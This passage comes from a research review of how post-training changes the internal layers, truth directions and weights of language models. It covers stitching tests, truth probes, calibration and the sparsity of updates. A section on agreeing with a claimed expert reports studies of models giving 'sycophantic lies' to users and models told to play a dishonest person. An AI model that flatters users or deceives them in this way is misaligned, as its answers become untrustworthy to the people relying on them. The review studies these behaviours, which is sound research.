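Zhou's explanation is that familiar words already evoke the requested form in the base model, so new late layers can work with its state. An invented code means nothing to the base model, so some layer has to learn what it stands for. The late layers could in principle have learned this alone, since they can attend to the code's tokens. In Qwen, the high values suggest that the early layers learned an important part of it, rather than the late layers learning it all.

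In Llama, C was strongly negative with familiar wording, meaning that the late change added much more after the base model's state than after its own model's state. The early and late changes apparently had overlapping effects. With codes, C averaged −0.68 and was still negative in two of three runs. In those two runs, the codes reduced the overlap, but the late change still added more after the base model's state. Zhou acknowledges the negative values and claims only a shift towards greater dependence, not a positive C for every new code.

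The size of the shift also depends on the comparison token. Zhou first used the base model's most likely alternative under each prompt, but the familiar and coded prompts gave the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to a shared alternative before averaging the runs. When Zhou scored the target token alone, the shift in Llama was almost unchanged at +4.13, but in Qwen it fell to +2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, especially in Qwen.

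The experiment doesn't show why instruction-tuned models have a positive C. Their training differs from the experiment's in many other ways, and most instructions use words the base model already knows. The experiment also doesn't show that learning any new skill makes late layers depend on earlier ones, since it covers only one simple task in two base models.

### Coordinates, boundaries and tokens

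A positive C could be an artifact if the two checkpoints represented the same information along different directions. To check this, Zhou used half of the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned the two checkpoints' states, then repeated the test on the other half. C was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it.

This rules out one overall rotation as the cause, but not smaller mismatches that vary with the input. Hybrids can have such mismatches, and in Laubrock's stitching experiments on truth and authorship, some behaved unlike either of the models they came from. Another of Zhou's controls used signed permutations to scramble the change while preserving its size, and produced a result 0.31 times as large as the original. So the size of the change alone can't account for C.

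C was positive in every family at every boundary, but its size depended on where the boundary was. Averaged over the five families, C was 1.67 with the cut at 40% of the network's depth, 1.80 at 50%, and 0.84 at 90%. It was still 0.34 when only the final layer came from the other model. This suggests that the dependence is gradual, with no single layer where a self-contained late part begins.

The test also selects unusual tokens, because it measures C at the first place where the models disagree. At random later disagreements, C was 56% as large. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at a position before the models disagreed, C was only 3% as large. The average interaction over all tokens is therefore probably smaller than the main result. On text that either model generated by itself, C was still about 1.5.

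### Mixed models in practice

A more basic objection is that nobody uses a model with the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. The two halves were never trained to work together, so a hybrid might fail for reasons unrelated to how either original model works. Zhou accepts that the test measures how compatible the halves are at one token, not how hybrids behave when they write whole answers.

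Zhou also tested whether such tokens affect the rest of an answer. Meta's Instruct model solved 74.9% of grade-school mathematics problems when forced to use its own token at the first disagreement about content, and 71.7% when forced to use the base model's token. The final Tülu 3 model solved 80.9% and 78.4%, respectively. One token can therefore affect the final answer, but the post-trained model wrote the rest of each solution, so this test provides little evidence about hybrids.

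In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou replaced the late feed-forward blocks of instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with those of the base model and had the hybrid write whole answers of up to 512 tokens. On prompts that tested an assistant's manner, judges preferred the original instruction-tuned model to the hybrid in 94.7% of comparisons. The replacement lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and it raised the score on reasoning problems from 85.0% to 92.5%.

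Replacing the early blocks instead barely changed the ratings of the model's manner, which were 4.75 compared with 4.73 for the original. If Gemma's late blocks depend on earlier changes, those changes must be mostly in the middle layers or the attention blocks. But Zhou chose Gemma because it had shown the largest late effects, so it may not be typical.

Some systems mix computations from different models. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a serving system that lets one fine-tuned model reuse the keys and values another has stored, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt itself.

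When the system reused every layer, most pairs of models lost more than half of their score on a question-answering benchmark. However, only about 11% of layers were sensitive when reused one at a time, and recomputing a selected group of layers avoided most of the loss. *LRAgent* (2026) later used this approach with a third of the layers (11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct).

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used the same kind of exchange to find out where fine-tuned behaviours come from. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks, then swapped the stored keys and values between each original model and its fine-tuned version. Habits such as always answering in German usually transferred when the original model received the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values for the prompt. Skills such as converting sentences into a formal structure mostly did not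 transfer, and depended on using the fine-tuned weights to generate the answer.

Their results include both kinds of interaction. For one harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5, the original model needed both the fine-tuned weights and the stored states of all but the last prompt token. For step-by-step reasoning in Llama, either alone was enough. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored states. These experiments divide the computation between the prompt and the answer, not between lower and upper layers, so they don't measure C. They do show that a similar dependence can affect whole answers.

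### When fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit

The idea that fine-tuning improves what a base model already does predates the four-cell test. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how the original Llama 7B keeps track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and asks what one of them contains. They found 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy when all other heads were effectively disabled.

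The same heads accounted for most of the performance in three fine-tuned models. In Goat, a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, they reached 73% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. A separate search in Goat found a larger circuit of 175 heads that contained most of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the existing circuit and added heads that performed the same kind of function.

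To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues inserted the outputs of selected heads from Goat into Llama. The outputs of the heads at the end of the circuit, which fetch the name of the object, were enough to raise Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Goat had computed those outputs from its own earlier states, so they already contained any improvement made in earlier layers, and the result doesn't show that a late change works by itself. Inserting the outputs of heads that pass on the object's position also helped, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came from earlier in the circuit.

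The missing comparison would put the new weights of the last heads into Llama and run them on Llama's own states. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran a similar test on a different behaviour, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads responsible into the post-trained model. The post-trained model still followed hints about as often as before, so those weights did not account for the difference between the two models.

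Changing an earlier state had a much larger effect. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between the states of an SFT model and base Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 and added it to the base model. The base model then gave in to hints in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the SFT model, so its later layers could evidently produce the behaviour without fine-tuning. However, it answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so the intervention did some general damage.

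In both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they also swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the DPO and RL checkpoints. Whichever checkpoint received the patterns, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. This similarity suggests that the patterns interact little with the rest of the network. But the patterns also depend on the earlier layers of the checkpoint they came from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the six layers' weights.

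*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) found similar reuse in models trained to rely on the prompt over what they had memorized. After SFT or DPO, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as in the instruction-tuned starting model. Adding a direction found in the starting model to that same model produced 35% of the improvement from DPO. An existing mechanism can account for part of a gain, but finding the same heads before and after training doesn't show that a change in one of them would work without the others.

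### What remains of the three views

The compact view is best supported for a state or direction that the base model's later layers can use. It is less well supported for late layers, because the instruction-tuned models' late layers lost about two thirds of their effect when given the base model's states. OpenMath2 is an exception, at least for the tokens that Zhou tested.

C is positive in all five families, which contradicts the strict form of the second view, that post-training changes only the late readout. If that were true, both models would have the same state at the cut, and C would be zero. The experiments on object tracking and hints fit a weaker form, in which post-training strengthens and redirects existing mechanisms.

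A positive C supports the third view most, but this support is limited. It shows that changes on both sides of the cut work together, as pairs of instruction vectors sometimes do, but not how many layers are involved. One changed component in layer 10 and another in layer 25 could produce the same C as small changes in every layer.

Studies that attribute an effect to late layers should therefore report how well those layers work on top of the base model's earlier layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, found that the weights of OLMo 2 13B changed most in the late layers and inferred that these layers mainly encode knowledge for the new task. Swapping early or late blocks of layers between the base and SFT models lowered performance, while swapping middle blocks sometimes improved it slightly. These results don't show whether the late changes would work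 without the earlier ones.

Zhou recommends reporting Δ_B and C alongside the usual Δ_D, which requires no new training. Publishing all four scores would be even better, because they also show what the early change achieves with the base model's late layers. Readers could then tell whether the late change works alone, needs the early change, or mostly repeats its effect.

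## Do the located layers and directions hold when the prompt changes?

Researchers used narrow sets of prompts to find most of the layers and directions described so far. For example, the truth directions that carried over from base Llama to its post-trained versions came from short statements that followed four worked examples. A layer or direction that works only for such prompts would explain little about how a model handles ordinary conversation.

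A probe can fail on a new kind of prompt for two reasons. It may have learned a superficial cue that correlated with truth in its training data but doesn't in the new prompts. Better training data can fix this. Or the probe may have found a real representation of truth, but the model computes truth along another direction, in another layer or at another token under the new prompt. In that case, no single site represents truth in general, and comparing a base and a post-trained model at one site can be misleading.

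### New tasks

A probe trained on one dataset often performs poorly on another. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on new questions from the same benchmark, but it did not generalise to eight other datasets.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested transfer more broadly, using base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The models generated free-form answers, and the probes predicted whether those answers were correct rather than whether a given statement was true.

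Probes worked best at the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In post-trained Mistral, AUROC there was 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 at the last token of the response. Always probing the last token of the response would therefore underestimate what the model represents, and by more on some tasks than on others.

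Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on another, but a score based only on the output logits mostly did as well. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The patterns were similar in the base and post-trained models. Their measure of transfer, the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, also counts a completely reversed ranking as a success. A probe that rated every false negated statement above every true one would get a perfect score, so the scores may overstate how well the probes transfer.

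Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probed three post-trained models (Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) on seven tasks, at the last layer and three quarters of the way through the model. In Qwen, most pairs of task directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between those sets. A probe trained on six tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than one trained on that task, and no weighted sum of the six tasks' directions closed the gap. They conclude that a model has several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

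Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (true within a story) and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, layer-33 probes trained on one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others. These probes failed on two kinds of lying, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The researchers therefore argue that general and specific truth directions coexist.

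The results of these two studies agree more than their conclusions do. In both, a probe works on the tasks it was trained on, and the failures occur on other tasks. Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. A jointly trained probe may therefore be little more than a sum of nearly independent directions, an explanation that Ying and colleagues also consider. If so, its success on known tasks doesn't mean it will work on a new one.

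Steering with the general direction also made right answers less likely relative to wrong ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 increases the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only 5%. Still, they give no reason to expect that the model uses the direction that classifies best across prompts.

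### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. It gives equal weight to every dimension of the internal state, although the states vary almost entirely along a small number of them. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of two probes, a and b, by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

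Suppose the states have two independent dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because they differ only in the second dimension, where the states vary little. The probes would therefore rank most statements in a similar order.

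The weighted cosine similarity between probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The higher figure is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, the result shows that a low cosine similarity between probes trained on two prompts, or on two checkpoints, doesn't establish that the model represents truth differently. Testing a probe directly on the other prompt or checkpoint is safer.

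### Negation at different depths

Levinstein and Herrmann reported one of the first clear failures when they tested an early type of truth probe on negated versions of its training statements. Its accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that such probes may identify features that merely correlate with truth.

Whether a truth direction holds when the prompt changes depends heavily on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four post-trained Llama and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle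 layers, it ranked them correctly.

The two-dimensional account of truth describes this change well. At layer 7, the part that "not" reverses (q in the earlier formula) accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general part (g) for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about a third each, and in later layers g dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional account describes a temporary stage of the computation rather than a fixed feature of the model.

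This suggests another explanation for the sign change that SFT produced in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Two thirds of the way up, the base versions of those models behaved like the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SFT may have made an existing transition happen at a lower layer instead of creating a new representation. Testing the same transfer at every layer of the base and SFT checkpoints would show whether this is right.

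In Llama, post-training seems to move the best layer very little. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) ran the negation test on several Llama base models and their chat versions, and the best layers were the same or one apart (12 and 13 in Llama 2 7B, 33 in both versions of Llama 3.1 70B). The paper proposes that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. The layer-by-layer results only partly fit this, because the same probe on the same model can get every answer wrong at layer 7 and be right at about layer 16.

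The layer at which truth becomes decodable also depends on a statement's content. Poulis and colleagues could decode it in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only much later for arithmetic. It also appeared late for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A layer chosen for statements about capitals may therefore be too early for statements that the model has to work out.

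### Asking for a judgment

Poulis and colleagues also compared a bare statement with the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the new prompt in some layers. The loss was large across the layers for statements that require counting and moderate for arithmetic.

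The information was still present at layer 25, where probes trained on simple sums transferred to simple facts even better when the prompt asked for a judgment, with an average AUROC of 1.0 instead of 0.96. Probes trained on sums with two operations improved from weak transfer to 0.96. The question therefore seems to have made the model represent truth more similarly across different kinds of statements. The prompts also ended in different tokens, but replacing the colon at the end of the question prompt with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was decodable.

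A direction that appears only when the prompt asks for a judgment could encode the word the model is about to write. This may be true of the directions that Du and colleagues took from the last token. But the prompts that Poulis and colleagues used included one that asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and one that asked a yes-or-no question, and the directions from the different questions were closely aligned. This suggests that the directions don't encode one particular answer word, though they could still encode more generally whether the model is about to affirm or deny.

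*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to context, so a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe rates that statement. Models also rely on largely different attention heads for instructions and for worked examples. A direction found with examples in the prompt may likewise not be the one that matters without them.

Poulis and colleagues tested four models, all post-trained, so we don't know whether a base model's truth direction also turns when the prompt contains a question. If it turns less, post-training has taught the model to treat a request for a judgment differently from a sentence it only reads. Comparing base and post-trained models on only one kind of prompt would miss this effect.

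### Typos, odd word order and translation

Most of these tests apply a probe trained on the original text to new text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained new probes on the altered text, so a failure can't be due to a cue the probe learned from the original wording. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

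In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96 when the statements were in their original form. Adding typos or changing the punctuation or word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to how surprising the altered text was to the model. Translation lowered it sharply, even though the translated text was no more surprising than the original. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge itself is tied to familiar wording.

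Negation was the exception, as new probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. Haller and colleagues infer that earlier failures on negation came from the probes. But these probes, like Laubrock's, were given only negated statements, so they could succeed by detecting whether the original statement was true and reversing the answer. The models' own answers were worse on negated statements.

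The paper measures robustness by how steeply AUROC falls as the text becomes more surprising. It reports this slope for the original OLMo 7B before and after post-training. A more negative slope means a steeper fall.

| What is measured | Simple statements, base / post-trained | MMLU, base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.79 / −0.84 | −0.23 / −0.66 |
| Non-linear probe | −1.45 / −1.37 | −0.40 / −0.49 |
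| The model's own judgment | −0.07 / −0.54 | −0.14 / −0.53 |

Post-training made no clear difference for the probes, since even the gap for the linear probe on MMLU is within the range of error. This fits the second view. The model's own judgments became more sensitive to wording, but that may be because the model got better at judging the original statements. If the base model judged them poorly, it had little accuracy to lose when the wording changed. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of a comparison of sizes for the same reason.

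The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, yet one is −5.30, and an ordinary standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. A larger model may also assign higher probability to all the text, which makes the same loss of accuracy look steeper. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 70B appeared to be the least robust model.

A more basic limit is that the best layer was chosen on the original text and kept for the altered text. If a model needs a few more layers to process a misspelled sentence, truth could become decodable at a later layer, and a probe at the original layer would miss it. The experiment therefore rules out a bad cue as the explanation, but not the possibility that the computation moved to another layer.

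### Agreeing with an expert

Ying and colleagues ran the test closest to a real conversation. They asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question after a biography in which the user claims relevant expertise and names an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. For comparison, they used cases with the same biography and question in which the user named the model's original answer.

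Truth probes trained on four kinds of true and false statements barely detected sycophantic lies, but they did better in base models. Their AUROC on these lies was as follows.

| Model size | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. The best layer was the same before and after post-training in every pair of models, so the direction changed more than the depth in this study. But in two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly.

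The explanation also depends on whether the model was lying. If the user is a professor of physics who prefers answer D, moving towards D can be a reasonable response to evidence. A model that has changed its estimate would represent D as more likely to be true, and a good truth probe should then not classify its answer as a lie. Post-training could have made the models more likely to learn from the user rather than more likely to deceive. Applying the probe to each option before and after the biography, without asking for an answer, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

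The researchers' other test of lying distinguishes truth from honesty more clearly. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they break that role. Under these reversed labels, a probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracks whether the model is playing its role should score close to 1. The truth probes scored only slightly above 0.5, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the reversed labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is consistent with it having partly learned literal truth with true and false swapped.

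### What the chat template adds

The chat template's special tokens, which separate the user's text from the answer, appear in every post-training conversation, but a base model may have no established use for them. In this respect they resemble the invented codes in Zhou's experiment, which some layer had to learn to interpret.

Two lines of evidence suggest that post-training makes use of template tokens. Laubrock reports that Minder and colleagues, using crosscoders, found much of what chat training adds concentrated at these tokens. When Loos and Eberle exchanged stored keys and values between models, fine-tuned behaviours transferred mainly through the positions of the template and the system prompt, the instructions that developers place before the conversation.

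These findings are another reason why it is risky to compare a base model run on plain text with a post-trained model run in its template. The base model's run has no template tokens, so there is nothing to compare with the post-trained model's activations at those tokens.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests post-trained models with and without the chat template to separate the effects of training and prompt format on calibration. The table shows the expected calibration error on MMLU for four ways of measuring confidence, averaged over six pairs of models.

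| Measure of confidence | Base, plain | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Training accounts for 83% of the total increase for the probability of the letter, but only about 70% for the two kinds of stated confidence, so the format matters more for stated confidence. These figures are averages, and the template can have opposite effects on different models. For stated percentages, it lowered the error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.65 to 0.51 but raised the 70B version's error from 0.21 to 0.41.

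The repair of negated statements that Laubrock found appears with plain prompts, as does most of this miscalibration. Template tokens may account for much of the effect of post-training when they are present, but at least some effects occur without them.

The table lacks a fourth condition, the base model with the template, so we can't tell whether the template harms calibration only after the model has learned what it means. If the template raises the base model's error just as much, the format itself causes the harm. If it has no effect on the base model, the last column reflects something the model learned to do at those tokens during post-training.

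### Whose answer it is

A chat template also marks who is speaking. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this affects the confidence of post-trained models. It presented each option of a multiple-choice question either as the model's earlier answer or as part of the user's message, and the model then rated how likely that option was to be correct.

The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. On average, the difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence expressed in words. The difference also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on questions without answer options. GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

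Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's ratings should add up to 100%. The ratings totaled 135–243% when the answers were presented as the user's, depending on the measure, and 198–315% when the answers were presented as the model's own. The paper therefore recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. This lowered the calibration error, but three quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that makes a model less confident in general would also lower it. The ratings did not clearly separate right from wrong answers in either format.

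The paper calls the effect an "ownership bias" and suggests that models trust an answer because they assume they had a reason to give it. But the experimenters put the answers into the model's turn, including ones it would never have chosen, so the effect must come from how the prompt presents an answer, not from the model recognising its own work. In Laubrock's pilot study, two commercial models classified at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, which also gives little reason to expect such recognition.

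The prompts differed in more than the speaker. In the version with stated percentages, one prompt asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, and the other asks about "the answer". Only the user's version introduces the question as coming with an answer, and the template tokens around the answer also differ. Changing the speaker, the pronoun and the introduction separately would show how much each contributes.

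In Gemma, researchers found that the newline directly after the answer carried much of the model's confidence. Moving an answer into the user's turn changes the tokens that follow it, so that site may no longer exist. To test the effect of the speaker, researchers could place the same answer in the model's turn and in the user's turn, then swap the states just after it. If the rating follows the swapped states, the format affects how the model assesses the answer; otherwise, the format acts later, when the model turns its assessment into a rating.

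### Finding out why a probe failed

If a probe trained on bare statements fails when the prompt asks a question, the following procedure would show whether the probe relied on a superficial cue or the computation has moved.

1. Train a better probe on the old prompt, with plain and negated statements on many topics, so that no simple cue predicts truth. Test it on the new prompt at the same layer and token. If it works, the original probe had learned a cue.
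2. If it fails, train another probe at the same site on the new prompt, again with varied statements. If this one works, the information is still there but lies along a different direction.
3. If that fails too, train probes at every other layer and token. Success elsewhere means that the information has moved. Failure everywhere means that no linear probe can decode it under this prompt.
4. Under the new prompt, patch the state at the site from a true statement into a false one, and compare the effect with other sites. This shows whether the model's answer depends on the information there.

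No study above completes all four steps. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes but kept the layer fixed. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer, but only at the last token, and did not examine the models' answers. For simple facts, their results suggest the second outcome, in which the direction changes but the information stays at the last token.

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to run the whole procedure on a base model and its post-trained version with identical prompts. They would also need several wordings of each prompt, because rewording can reverse an effect, as it did for many of Laubrock's authorship judgments. If the truth direction rotates in both models when the prompt changes, that reflects how they learned to handle questions in pretraining. If it rotates only in the post-trained model, post-training has made the representation of truth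 depend on what the user asks.

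## Do they hold across model families and training recipes?

A finding about a layer or direction that holds for many prompts in one model may not hold in another. Model families differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training recipe, and any of these could change where an effect appears.

### Comparing layers between models

Models differ in their number of layers, and larger models don't always have more. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, but Qwen2.5 7B has 28. Layer 16 is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and well below the middle of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Researchers therefore often report relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total.

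Comparing layers by relative depth adjusts for the number of layers in each model, but it is valid only if every model devotes the same share of its layers to each step of a computation. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, measured where three post-trained models begin to retrieve the answer to a multiple-choice question. The last layer before retrieval was 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 27 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Layer 16 in Llama has the same relative depth as layer 21 in Gemma, six layers too early.

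It is safer to compare sites by their place in the computation. In Llama, a user's opinion begins to affect the state at the last token around layer 12, about five layers before retrieval. Researchers can look for the same order of events in another model without knowing how deep in that model they occur. Sites with the same layer number can also be at different relative depths. Laubrock's patches for negated statements worked best at layer 12 in both OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which is 38% of the way up OLMo and 25% of the way up Gemma.

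### How far post-training moves the weights

Wang compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning changed all 291 weight matrices and vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and all but two of the 339 in Qwen2.5 7B. Yet the base and tuned versions of every layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The table gives the relative size of the change, averaged over layers.

| Model | Layers | Relative change |
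|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.156 |

The high similarity adds little to these figures. If the two versions of a weight vector have the same length and differ by a relative amount ε, their cosine similarity is

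1 − ε²/2.

A change of 11% therefore still leaves a similarity of 0.994.

The size of the change depends as much on the release as on the model family. Post-training changed the first version of Mistral 7B by 0.140 and the third by only 0.006. In Gemma's 2B models, the change fell from 0.610 in the first generation to 0.049 in the second, while Llama 2 7B (0.052) and Llama 3.1 8B changed by about the same amount. Wang links the large changes in Llama 3.2 to heavier preference training, but warns that architecture and data also differ between these models. The figures are also rough, since a second analysis in the same paper gives 0.016 for the third version of Mistral.

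The distribution of changes across layers also differs between models. The changes are fairly even in Mistral and Qwen and largest in the first and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern depends on the measure: relative change peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the top, while change measured by cosine similarity increases towards the top. If the weight vectors kept the same length, the two measures should rank layers similarly, so one of them probably reflects something else, such as changes in length or limited numerical precision.

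These measurements are also relevant to patching and stitching between checkpoints, which assume that both networks use the same directions. Wang gradually replaced the tuned weights of one layer at a time with base weights and measured the prediction loss on ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen models, the loss rose by at most 0.006 nats. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, replacing the last layer's weights raised it by 2.8 nats.

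The loss rose even more, by up to 9 nats for a single layer, in Qwen's coding and mathematics models, which start from the same base weights but go through a long phase of further pretraining. Across four such models, cosine similarity to the base was only 0.53 to 0.75. So a shared base model is not enough to justify swapping parts between two checkpoints.

### Why a small change in weights can have a large effect

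Mistral's change of 0.6% is the smallest in the table, yet it accounts for most of the model's assistant behavior. Wang replaced all 32 tuned layers with base layers, keeping only the tuned model's input and output weights. The MMLU score stayed at about 61%, but the model went back to continuing text like a base model.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 weights, each either 1 or −1, and receives a state whose 4,096 numbers are also 1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the dot product of weights and state is typically about √4096 = 64 in size. Training now moves every weight by 0.006 in the direction that matches the sign of the state. The relative change is only 0.6%, but the dot product rises by

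4,096 · 0.006 ≈ 25,

more than a third of its typical size. Many tiny changes add up when they all point the same way for a particular input, and the same can happen in every layer. Small changes are therefore compatible with a widely distributed mechanism.

### Sparse updates after RL

Reinforcement learning seems to change far fewer weights than SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

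The updates are sparse but spread throughout the model. Nearly every layer and matrix has a similar share of changed weights, except the normalisation layers, which hardly change. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged and altered about 1.5 billion. The changes to each matrix also have almost full rank, so they can't be reduced to a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and over 90% of their weights were identical to the originals'. Updating this subset was therefore enough for the training to succeed, but the subset is spread through the whole network.

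#### The role of rounding

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. About 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% keep the same value in bfloat16, the number format in which models usually run. A weight in this format changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. A typical RL learning rate produces updates of about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 in the same direction to change the rounded weight. The training software accumulates these updates in more precise copies of the weights.

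Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the checkpoint comparison in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test that accounts for this rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, which is too coarse for small weights. With the better test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

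They argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because RL tends to change certain weights. They compared which weights had changed in a middle layer across five RL runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The updates also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest components, whereas SFT changes those weights more.

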